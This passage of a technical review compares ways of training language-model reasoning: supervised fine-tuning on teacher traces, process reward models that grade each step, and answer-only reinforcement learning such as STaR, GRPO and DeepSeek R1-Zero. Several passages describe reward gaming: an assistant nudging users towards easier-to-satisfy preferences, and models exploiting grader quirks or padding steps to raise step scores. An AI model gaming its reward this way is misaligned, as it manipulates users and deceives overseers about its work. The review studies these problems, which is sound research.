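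| Student and training set | Full trace | Start only | End only | Start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, s1 questions with DeepSeek-R1 traces | 73.5% | 73.7% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 | 65.8% | 62.2% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 | 59.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% | 60.0% |

The gains from cutting the middle are small, and for the 32B model nearly all of the gain comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems. The safer conclusion is that the cut does no harm, which is still surprising because the student trains on incomplete solutions.

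Hwang and colleagues looked for the reason in models that had not yet trained on any traces. When they deleted part of a trace and had the model answer again, the answer changed least if the deleted part came from the middle. Replacing part of the trace with the model's own text made the original answer slightly more probable when the replacement was in the middle, and slightly less probable when it was at the start or the end. They suggest that the student fills the gap from its own knowledge. The start usually sets out the problem and the end settles the answer, which also fits the trouble s1 had when its examples were missing their endings.

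More elaborate trimming did no better. The 32B model scored 73.9% after removal of steps that resembled earlier ones, and 74.4% after removal of steps to which a model assigned low probability. When Claude Sonnet 4 compressed the traces, the score fell to 60.1%, far below the score with full traces. Compressed traces keep the main ideas but lose the teacher's wording and the rhythm of its steps. Since the score fell so much without these, the student must be learning a good deal from how the reasoning is written.

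### Does the student learn more than the look of reasoning?

Critics of SFT argue that a model trained to reproduce text can pick up the words "wait" and "let me check" without learning when a check is necessary, or learn which formula tends to follow which phrase without learning when the formula applies. According to studies in Yu and colleagues' survey, as few as ten examples with corrupted content can raise a model's scores substantially, which would be odd if the model were learning from the content.

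In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models check a theorem's conditions before using it. They asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applied to triangles with various angles. Including the words "right angle" in the question made models more likely to answer "yes", even when the angle was not 90 degrees. Fine-tuning on ordinary solutions from MATH lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score on held-out MATH problems from 30.6% to 23.4%, and its score on GSM1K, a test of basic arithmetic, from 56.3% to 39.0%. The same fine-tuning raised Mistral 7B's MATH score from 40.6% to 44.4% but lowered its GSM1K score from 39.9% to 26.7%.

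Peng and colleagues turned the same MATH training set into about 6,400 statements of theorems, each with its conditions, counterexamples and an account of which objects in a problem play which roles. They also added examples of how theorems combine. After SFT on this material, Llama scored 39.4% on MATH and Mistral 55.0%. Peng and colleagues don't conclude that SFT is the problem, and their results show that it can hurt or help a model depending on what the model has to imitate. The new text contains explanations that the original solutions lacked, so they changed more than the format.

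Ye and colleagues similarly argue that the quality of solutions matters. They sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades, based on how well they were organised, explained and checked. A model trained on the top grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained on the bottom grade. Models trained on better solutions also wrote longer responses and used words like "wait" and "maybe" more often, so some of the gain may have come from longer reasoning.

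The strength of the student model matters at least as much. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 32B, an older model of the same size, on the same 817 examples, it reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024. It therefore gained at most 10 points, compared with about 40 for Qwen2.5, whose pretraining included better mathematical data. Muennighoff and colleagues also suspect that their 1,000 examples activate an ability the model already had, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states that the ability is latent in the pretrained weights.

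The original argument was that written solutions teach a model what it could not have worked out alone. If the examples only activate an ability, they do less than that. Yu and colleagues also report evidence for the stronger claim, including studies in which SFT increased the number of problems a model could solve given many attempts. Another study found that models could combine simple skills from their training solutions to solve harder problems.

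Supplied solutions should help weak students the most, but weak students also struggle with long traces. Several studies in the survey got better results by giving them easier material. Some mixed in short solutions or traces from smaller teachers, and one trained a medium-sized model on the hard traces, then used it to write new traces for the small model.

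## The case for grading each step

Training on written solutions requires someone to write them. A grader only has to judge what the model wrote, so the model can use its own method and still get feedback on every step.

The main reason to look at the steps is that a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to work out how many masks he uses every two days. A DeepMind model whose training had rewarded only final answers correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the right answer, 12. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) picked this as an especially bad example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, but it would get full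 marks if only the final answer were checked.

In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued more broadly that for many important tasks, people have to judge the process because they can't rely on observed results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched earlier copies succeed. Likewise, nobody can grade a forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades in time to train a model on the result, but people can judge whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

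Their second reason is safety. Any measure of outcomes is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the task. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that earns reward for its users' overall satisfaction. It could gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, the later change in the users adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. (According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, the writer Holden Karnofsky credits the idea mainly to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It now also goes by the name MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".)

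Stuhlmüller and Byun weren't confident that grading steps would win out. They conceded that training a whole system on one measure almost always improves that measure, and that such systems had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Their safety argument also depends on the grader judging the step itself, a condition that is easy to overlook. Rating a step by how often it leads to a correct answer is still supervision of outcomes.

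### From step scores to a reward

A process reward model is usually a language model with further training to classify steps. It reads the question and the solution up to step t, then gives a probability r_t that the step is correct. With a label y_t of 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, training minimises

−Σ_t [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)]

so confident mistakes cost the most. Giving an incorrect step a probability of 0.99 adds 4.6 to the loss, while a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7.

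Suppose a solution has five steps and the grader estimates their probabilities of being correct as 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97. Their product, about 0.36, is the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct, and the fourth step, at 0.40, is the likely mistake. An outcome grader might also return 0.36, but that would not identify which step is likely wrong.

In best-of-N selection, the simplest use of the score, the model writes N solutions and a program submits the one with the highest score. Multiplying the step scores puts long solutions at a disadvantage. A hundred steps at 0.99 each have a product of 0.37, hardly higher than the product for the five-step solution with a probable error. Some graders therefore use the lowest step score instead, which would be 0.99 for the long solution and 0.40 for the short one.

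The scores can also guide training. In reinforcement learning, the model can receive a reward after each step instead of only after the answer, which makes it easier to tell which part of a failed attempt to discourage. Uesato and colleagues used a different method. They had their model generate 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated this until the model reached an answer. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting solutions.

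### Two experiments with human labels

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K using a 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators saw each problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Annotators also checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each main system to see how often the reasoning was faulty.

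| Training of the model | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Written solutions, then outcome grader's scores | Outcome grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
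| Written solutions, then step grader's scores | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The 3.4% rate of faulty reasoning was a large improvement on the previous best of 14.0%, but the system that achieved it used a grader trained only on final answers. The gaps between the last four rows are also too small to mean much, since the 3.4% becomes 0% if both annotators must agree on a mistake and 6.8% if one is enough.

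The outcome grader did so well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They also warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The experiment is good evidence for checking the steps, but it doesn't show that people have to label them.

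*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) made a stronger case for human labels. The OpenAI team collected about 80 times as many labels and used harder problems, from the MATH dataset. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly chose solutions that their latest step grader rated highly but that had wrong answers, because the grader must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a smaller experiment, each label on solutions chosen this way was about as useful as 2.6 labels on solutions chosen at random.

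Labellers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step had to make progress, while a neutral one was correct but made no progress. Labellers following these instructions could in principle catch the parity path "yes, no, yes, yes", whose entries are true but leave all the counting to the end. But the final scoring mostly ignored this distinction and treated neutral steps as positive, which worked slightly better than treating them as negative.

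For each of 500 test problems, the graders chose among 1,860 solutions from a model based on GPT-4. The step grader picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome grader and 69.6% for a majority vote. Rating each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores gave 77.6%. On 234 questions from recent school examinations and competitions in mathematics and science, the step grader scored 72.9%, the outcome grader 63.8% and the vote 61.3%.

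The two graders had learned from different solutions, which made the main comparison unfair. To fix this, Lightman and colleagues used the large step grader in place of human labellers and trained much smaller graders on identical solutions. One group learned from step labels, another from the large grader's verdict on each whole solution, and a third from a check of the final answer. The graders trained on step labels performed best with every amount of data. Those trained on whole-solution verdicts also did better than those trained on the answer check, probably because the check passes solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

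Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference between the graders because they had too few step labels. They also call their own result a "negative alignment tax", meaning the method they consider safer also performed better. That was encouraging for Stuhlmüller and Byun's position, but the experiment only tested how well the graders chose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, where a model can adapt to the grader.

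### Labels from repeated completions

Few could afford 800,000 human labels for each new kind of problem. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with a second model, the completer, which starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times, usually eight. A "hard" label counts the step as correct if at least one completion reaches the known answer. A "soft" label is the share of completions that do. This method produced step labels for about 440,000 solutions.

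Reinforcement learning on these step scores raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH and from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. Training on an outcome grader's scores instead gave 31.3% on MATH and 81.8% on GSM8K. Both rewards came from learned graders, so these results don't show how step scores compare with the exact answer checks used in RLVR.

After the grader was used to train the model with reinforcement learning, it no longer picked solutions better than a majority vote did. Before reinforcement learning, using the grader to pick from 256 solutions gave 37.3% accuracy on a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the grader gave 41.1% and the vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original grader was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model.

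The labels also depend heavily on the completer. A parity problem has only two possible answers, so a completer that guesses will get at least one of eight completions right 99.6% of the time. Under hard labeling, nearly every step would then be marked correct, including false ones. On a difficult problem, a good step can be marked incorrect. If the completer succeeds from that step only 5% of the time, all eight completions will fail in about two cases out of three. Sampling more completions makes it less likely that a good step is marked incorrect, but more likely that a false step is marked correct.

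Wang and colleagues found that hard labels agreed with their own judgement on 86% of 160 GSM8K steps. Agreement is much lower on harder material. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared such labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K and found agreement of only 61.0% to 66.5%. Many bad steps passed because the completer corrected the mistake. Using a language model to discard these completions raised agreement to as much as 71.0%.

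Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how the noise affects a grader. They trained 7-billion-parameter graders on three kinds of labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where a grader must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

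| Source of step labels | Training solutions | F1 on ProcessBench | Correct answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Majority vote, no grader | – | – | 66.2% |

The order reverses between the last two columns. Completions estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, which is what a best-of-8 test rewards, not whether the current step is right. On olympiad problems, an earlier grader from the same team with hard completion labels accepted only 28.0% of the fully correct solutions, while the grader with human labels accepted 87.3%. This is what we would expect if correct steps on hard problems are often labeled incorrect.

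Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only solutions where the completions and a language model agreed on where the error was. In Xie and colleagues' later comparison, the resulting grader scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, but its best-of-8 accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 75.8% for a plain vote. A grader can therefore become much better at finding mistakes while adding almost nothing to a vote on short mathematics problems.

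### Proofs without a final answer

The case for grading the reasoning is strongest for proofs, because there is nothing else to grade. Answer checks fail because the theorem states the conclusion in advance, and voting fails because two good proofs may have no sentence in common. A program can check every step of a proof in a formal language such as Lean, but most mathematical writing is not in Lean. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system from DeepSeek, therefore uses a learned proof verifier to train a model that writes proofs in ordinary language.

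The graders have also changed. Older ones return a probability immediately after reading a step, so they have the same depth limit as a model that must answer at once. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), GenPRM (2025) writes out its reasons before judging each step.

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a proof grader of this kind without human labels. They had Claude models write each proof as numbered sentences, each paired with a matching step in Lean. The models received no feedback from Lean, so their mistakes stayed in the proofs. Lean then checked the formal steps in order. Sentences before the first failure got the label "correct", and the failing sentence and everything after it got "incorrect". A second model removed failures that came only from the formal syntax. This produced 152,005 labels on 10,634 proofs.

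The grader reads only the ordinary sentences, reasons about them and gives a label for each, plus a verdict on the whole proof. Its reward for a flawed proof is

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

where R_c is the share of correct steps that it labels correct, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and V is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Take a proof of six steps in which the last two are wrong. A grader that flags only the sixth step gets 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.65. If it calls every step correct, R_i is zero and so is the reward. The formula scores the labels and the verdict, but not the reasoning that leads to them. The step grader's own chain of thought is therefore free-form.

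Training raised the share of held-out proofs in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model labelled every step correctly from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same training on PRM800K reached 60.3%. The held-out proofs came from the same process as the training data, so human-graded olympiad proofs are a better test. On those, the new grader scored 66.4% and the PRM800K grader 57.0%, where chance is 50%. When choosing among 16 proofs of one problem, the new grader picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice.

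That is a small gain, and labeling errors may again be part of the problem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 recheck 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, and in both classes it judged 13 of the 30 to be sound. Model size probably matters too. Four commercial models, including Opus 5, scored between 80.7% and 85.4% on the olympiad proofs with only a prompt. For grading proofs today, prompting a strong general model may work better than training a small specialist.

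### Why many recipes dropped step graders

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned from answer checks and a reward for format, is typical of training methods that don't grade steps. For a problem with a known answer, the check takes almost no compute and stays reliable as the model improves. A step grader is a learned model, with all the label noise described above. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using a step grader brings back the opacity and the openness to gaming that answer checks had removed. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can exploit the grader's systematic quirks without reasoning any better.

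If the reward is the product of the step scores, a model can raise it by writing fewer steps and leaving out the risky ones. If the reward is the average, the model can raise it by adding steps that are obviously true.

Some methods grade reasoning without checking whether it is correct. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) labels each sentence by its role in an argument, such as claim, evidence or doubt, and scores how well the roles fit together. Used as a reward on GSM8K, this score improved a model by 9.9% over its starting point, more than rewarding accuracy alone did. But on AIME problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 scored almost the same for their reasoning, 0.582 and 0.581, although they solved 32% and 92% of the problems. Because the score is so loosely related to correctness, a model could probably earn a high reward easily with reasoning that is well organised but wrong.

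In both early experiments, human labellers graded steps only up to the first mistake. This makes sense for a short textbook solution, but in a long reasoning trace, a model makes mistakes, detects them and tries something else. A grader that rejects everything after the first error would penalize the model for recovering. To avoid this, the grader has to distinguish abandoned ideas from errors that the answer still depends on.

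Step graders remain in use where a final answer is missing or gives too little information. *BioPRM* (2026) judges every step of a biological laboratory protocol and cites similar graders for science and medicine. In *PRO-Step*, a model answers questions from documents it retrieves, and the grader checks both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved passages support it. Agents are harder to grade this way. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so trainers have to estimate its value from the task's outcome.

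## The case for rewarding only the answer

Every form of step supervision assumes that somebody knows which steps a model should take, which may be false. People write solutions for other people, and *DeepSeek-R1* argues that these solutions often leave out the reflection and checking a model needs. It also argues that imitating human examples limits how well a model can perform. If a program can check the answer, the model can instead try many paths and learn from the ones that reach the right answer.

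DeepSeek had a practical objection to step graders as well: in general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a single step.

### Learning from successful attempts

The simplest version of this idea needs only ordinary fine-tuning. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with ten worked examples and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With the examples in its prompt, the model attempted every question in a training set. They kept the reasoning paths that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and had the new model attempt the questions again. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

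The loop stalls when the model can't solve any of the remaining problems, because failed attempts add nothing to the training set. STaR therefore shows the model the correct answer as a hint and lets it try again. For a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model writes reasoning that leads to that answer. The reasoning then goes into the training set without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.

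| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Answers only, no steps | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the result nearly matched the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model 30 times larger, fine-tuned on answers alone. Hints barely mattered on GSM8K, where they supplied only 0.5% of the training data, but they greatly sped up learning addition. One round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model mostly learned one length at a time, getting good at three-digit sums only after two-digit ones.

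The model didn't simply copy human methods. On GSM8K, its solutions had the same number of calculations as the human ones only a little over half the time. It solved one seven-step problem in a single step by ignoring redundant information. But when its solution was shorter, it had usually just skipped steps.

Checking only the answer also lets bad reasoning into the training set. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a guess is right 20% of the time. Some of the paths with correct answers only asserted that the chosen option had whatever property the question asked for. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled with more randomness to get more correct answers, they also got more lucky guesses, and the written working for addition problems became nonsense. The method also needs a model that already does better than chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't improve this way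 even on addition.

Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, keeps one correct path per problem in memory, so a problem with a stored path stays in training even when new attempts at it fail. They see STaR as a biased approximation to TRICE that gives difficult problems too little weight when the hint fails.

TRICE can also learn from failures. Let β be roughly the model's current success rate. If a new attempt is correct, training raises its probability with weight 1 − β. If the attempt is wrong, training raises the probability of the path in memory with full weight and lowers that of the wrong path with weight β. At a success rate of 90%, a new correct path gets a weight of only 0.1, while a wrong one gets 0.9. On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues report better results with TRICE than with STaR or even SFT on human-written solutions, as one would expect if human steps are not the best ones for a model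 to learn.

### How GRPO turns answers into updates

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR. It used an older algorithm called PPO, which trains a second model to predict, from a partial response, how much reward will follow. The second model is usually about as large as the first. Predicting the reward is especially hard for long reasoning, because the first model may later retract what it has written. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It removes the second model and instead compares several attempts at the same question with one another.

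Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Each attempt gets an advantage, which sets how hard training pushes its probability up or down:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the values would be 0.75 and −0.25, the same as TRICE's weights for a success and a failure at β = 0.25.

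Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare outcomes count for more. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each correct attempt gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65.

If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems of medium difficulty.

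Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as *VeriGate* points out. Take the parity path "odd, even, odd, odd" for 1, 0, 1, 1, which reaches the right answer through two false states. If it is one of the two successes, training pushes up all four words by +1.73, including the two false ones. An attempt with three correct states and a slip on the last gets −0.58 throughout. The method relies on averages: over many problems, good steps turn up more often in successful attempts than in failures. (GRPO can use step scores too. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).)

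The full objective adds two brakes. It is the average over attempts of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − c · KL

where ρ_i is the attempt's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so with ε = 0.2 a successful attempt earns nothing further once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. The KL term penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model. DeepSeek kept both brakes loose when it trained R1. It set ε to 10 in the first round of reinforcement learning and c to 0.001, and it replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps.

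### R1-Zero

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published the work that September. R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, is the clearest large test of answer-only training because its trainers supplied no reasoning paths. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. They trained it on problems from mathematics, programming, science and logic, but left out mathematical proofs.

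Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The responses also grew much longer, although the model was not rewarded for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model breaks off with "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the start. Some of the late growth came from DeepSeek doubling the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

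The model's self-correction may have come partly from its pretraining data, which DeepSeek acknowledges included a good deal of reasoning, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI models. To reduce the concern about those answers, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, so traces from reasoning models are evidently not essential for this kind of improvement.

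Rewarding only the answer seems to require a capable starting model. DeepSeek first tried a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their responses became repetitive as they got longer. Clear gains appeared only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Qwen2-Math-7B is an exception, perhaps because it specialises in mathematics.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. It satisfied only 46.6% of the prompts in IF-Eval, a test of following format instructions, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, satisfied 86.1%. Checking only the answer doesn't penalise these faults. It also doesn't reliably make the written steps matter to the answer, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally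 Important Reasoning*. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes other side effects, including models that are worse at judging their own certainty and less willing to decline a question.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek made R1 more readable by reintroducing some supplied reasoning paths, most of them derived from its own models' correct solutions. It collected thousands of correct, legible solutions from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on these to produce Dev1, the first intermediate version of R1.

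DeepSeek next used reinforcement learning on answers, with an extra reward for the share of words in the target language, to produce Dev2. It then sampled about 600,000 reasoning solutions, nearly all with verified answers, and added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation. To produce Dev3, it went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on this combined data. A final round of reinforcement learning combined answer checks with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

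| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
| Dev1: a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Dev2: reinforcement learning added | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| Dev3: 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 78.1% |
| R1: final reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

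R1 did much better than R1-Zero at programming (LiveCodeBench) and at following instructions. But R1-Zero scored higher on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%). These results suggest that human-style reasoning can hold a model back, but the two models differ in too many ways to establish this. In a more controlled test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the reasoning in one language and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores.

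The final round also showed why DeepSeek preferred answer checks to learned reward models. In one run against the learned helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the score on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used the learned reward models in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The main limit of rewarding only the answer is that it requires a reliable check. For writing and other tasks that lack one, DeepSeek went back to supervised examples written with human help and used only a short period of reinforcement learning.

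### Practice or a better teacher?

DeepSeek then compared the two kinds of training on the same smaller model, Qwen2.5 32B. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, and the other with only SFT on the 800,000 examples from R1's training.

| Training of Qwen2.5 32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
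| Reinforcement learning on answers | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on R1's examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Supplied paths clearly worked better for a model of this size with a much stronger teacher available. But most of those paths came from a model that had learned through reinforcement learning, so the result hardly counts against that method, since some model has to find good paths before others can learn from them. DeepSeek similarly recommends distillation as the economical choice for small models, but expects that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

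### The pass@k objection

The most influential criticism of RLVR is that it doesn't find any new paths. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once.

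Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and after training it solves A 80% of the time and B never. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 40%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%, while the trained model can't get above 50%.

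Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

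Lucky guesses could produce the same result, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on problems that it rarely solved. Of 25 such problems in GSM8K, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, five of six did, after the researchers set aside one ambiguous case. The programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

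Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model. The base model gave them high probabilities, similar to those of its own most typical responses, but this test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model. On AIME as a whole, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't. In contrast, a 7B model distilled from R1 by training on its solutions beat its base model at every k. They conclude that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR only makes existing ones more likely.

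They have good evidence that base models contain many unused solutions. With each of six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Their claims about RLVR in general are less secure, because they studied public recipes on fairly small models. They leave open whether a model given much more training would eventually surpass the base model. Increasing the attempts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

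### Can sharpening produce something new?

Making an existing reasoning path more likely can be very useful. If a model gets a problem right once in a hundred attempts, a user who can't check the answers can't tell which one is right, and a majority vote won't select it either. Pass@256 measures what a model could do with a perfect checker, which people often lack.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) goes further and argues that sharpening is how new abilities arise. Because errors compound, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step solution only about once in 1,250 attempts. If practice on easier problems raised accuracy on each step to 95%, the success rate on the 20-step problem would rise to 36%. The model could already do each step some of the time, but the full solution was practically out of reach before the practice. STaR's progress from shorter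 sums to longer ones looks like a small example of this.

This argument explains how RLVR could extend what a model solves, but not why pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how much a small increase in p improves pass@k. The improvement is proportional to k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, this is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and almost zero when p is one in eight. One success in eight attempts at a problem suggests a p of about one in eight, so further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256. But it can still concentrate the model on the paths it already uses most, making it less likely to use rarer paths that other problems need.

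(One success in eight is weak evidence about p. A problem with a true success rate of 1% will produce at least one success in about 8% of groups, and there pass@256 still has some room to improve. The argument holds for most problems, though.)

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or complete passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@1 on two harder test sets barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model already solved 64.3% of the training problems in at least seven of its eight attempts, up from 16.0%.

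The researchers also tracked individual problems. Some that the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others became unsolvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model has made real gains. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

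In their more convincing test, Chen and colleagues changed the training, updating the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. Its pass@256 on difficult test sets rose above the base model's. Under GRPO, eight wrong answers to a problem would give no training signal. Chen and colleagues instead score each wrong answer as −1, which presumably lets training shift the model away from the failures it sampled and towards other answers. So RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve, at least by this measure and on this small model, but the standard recipe hinders this.

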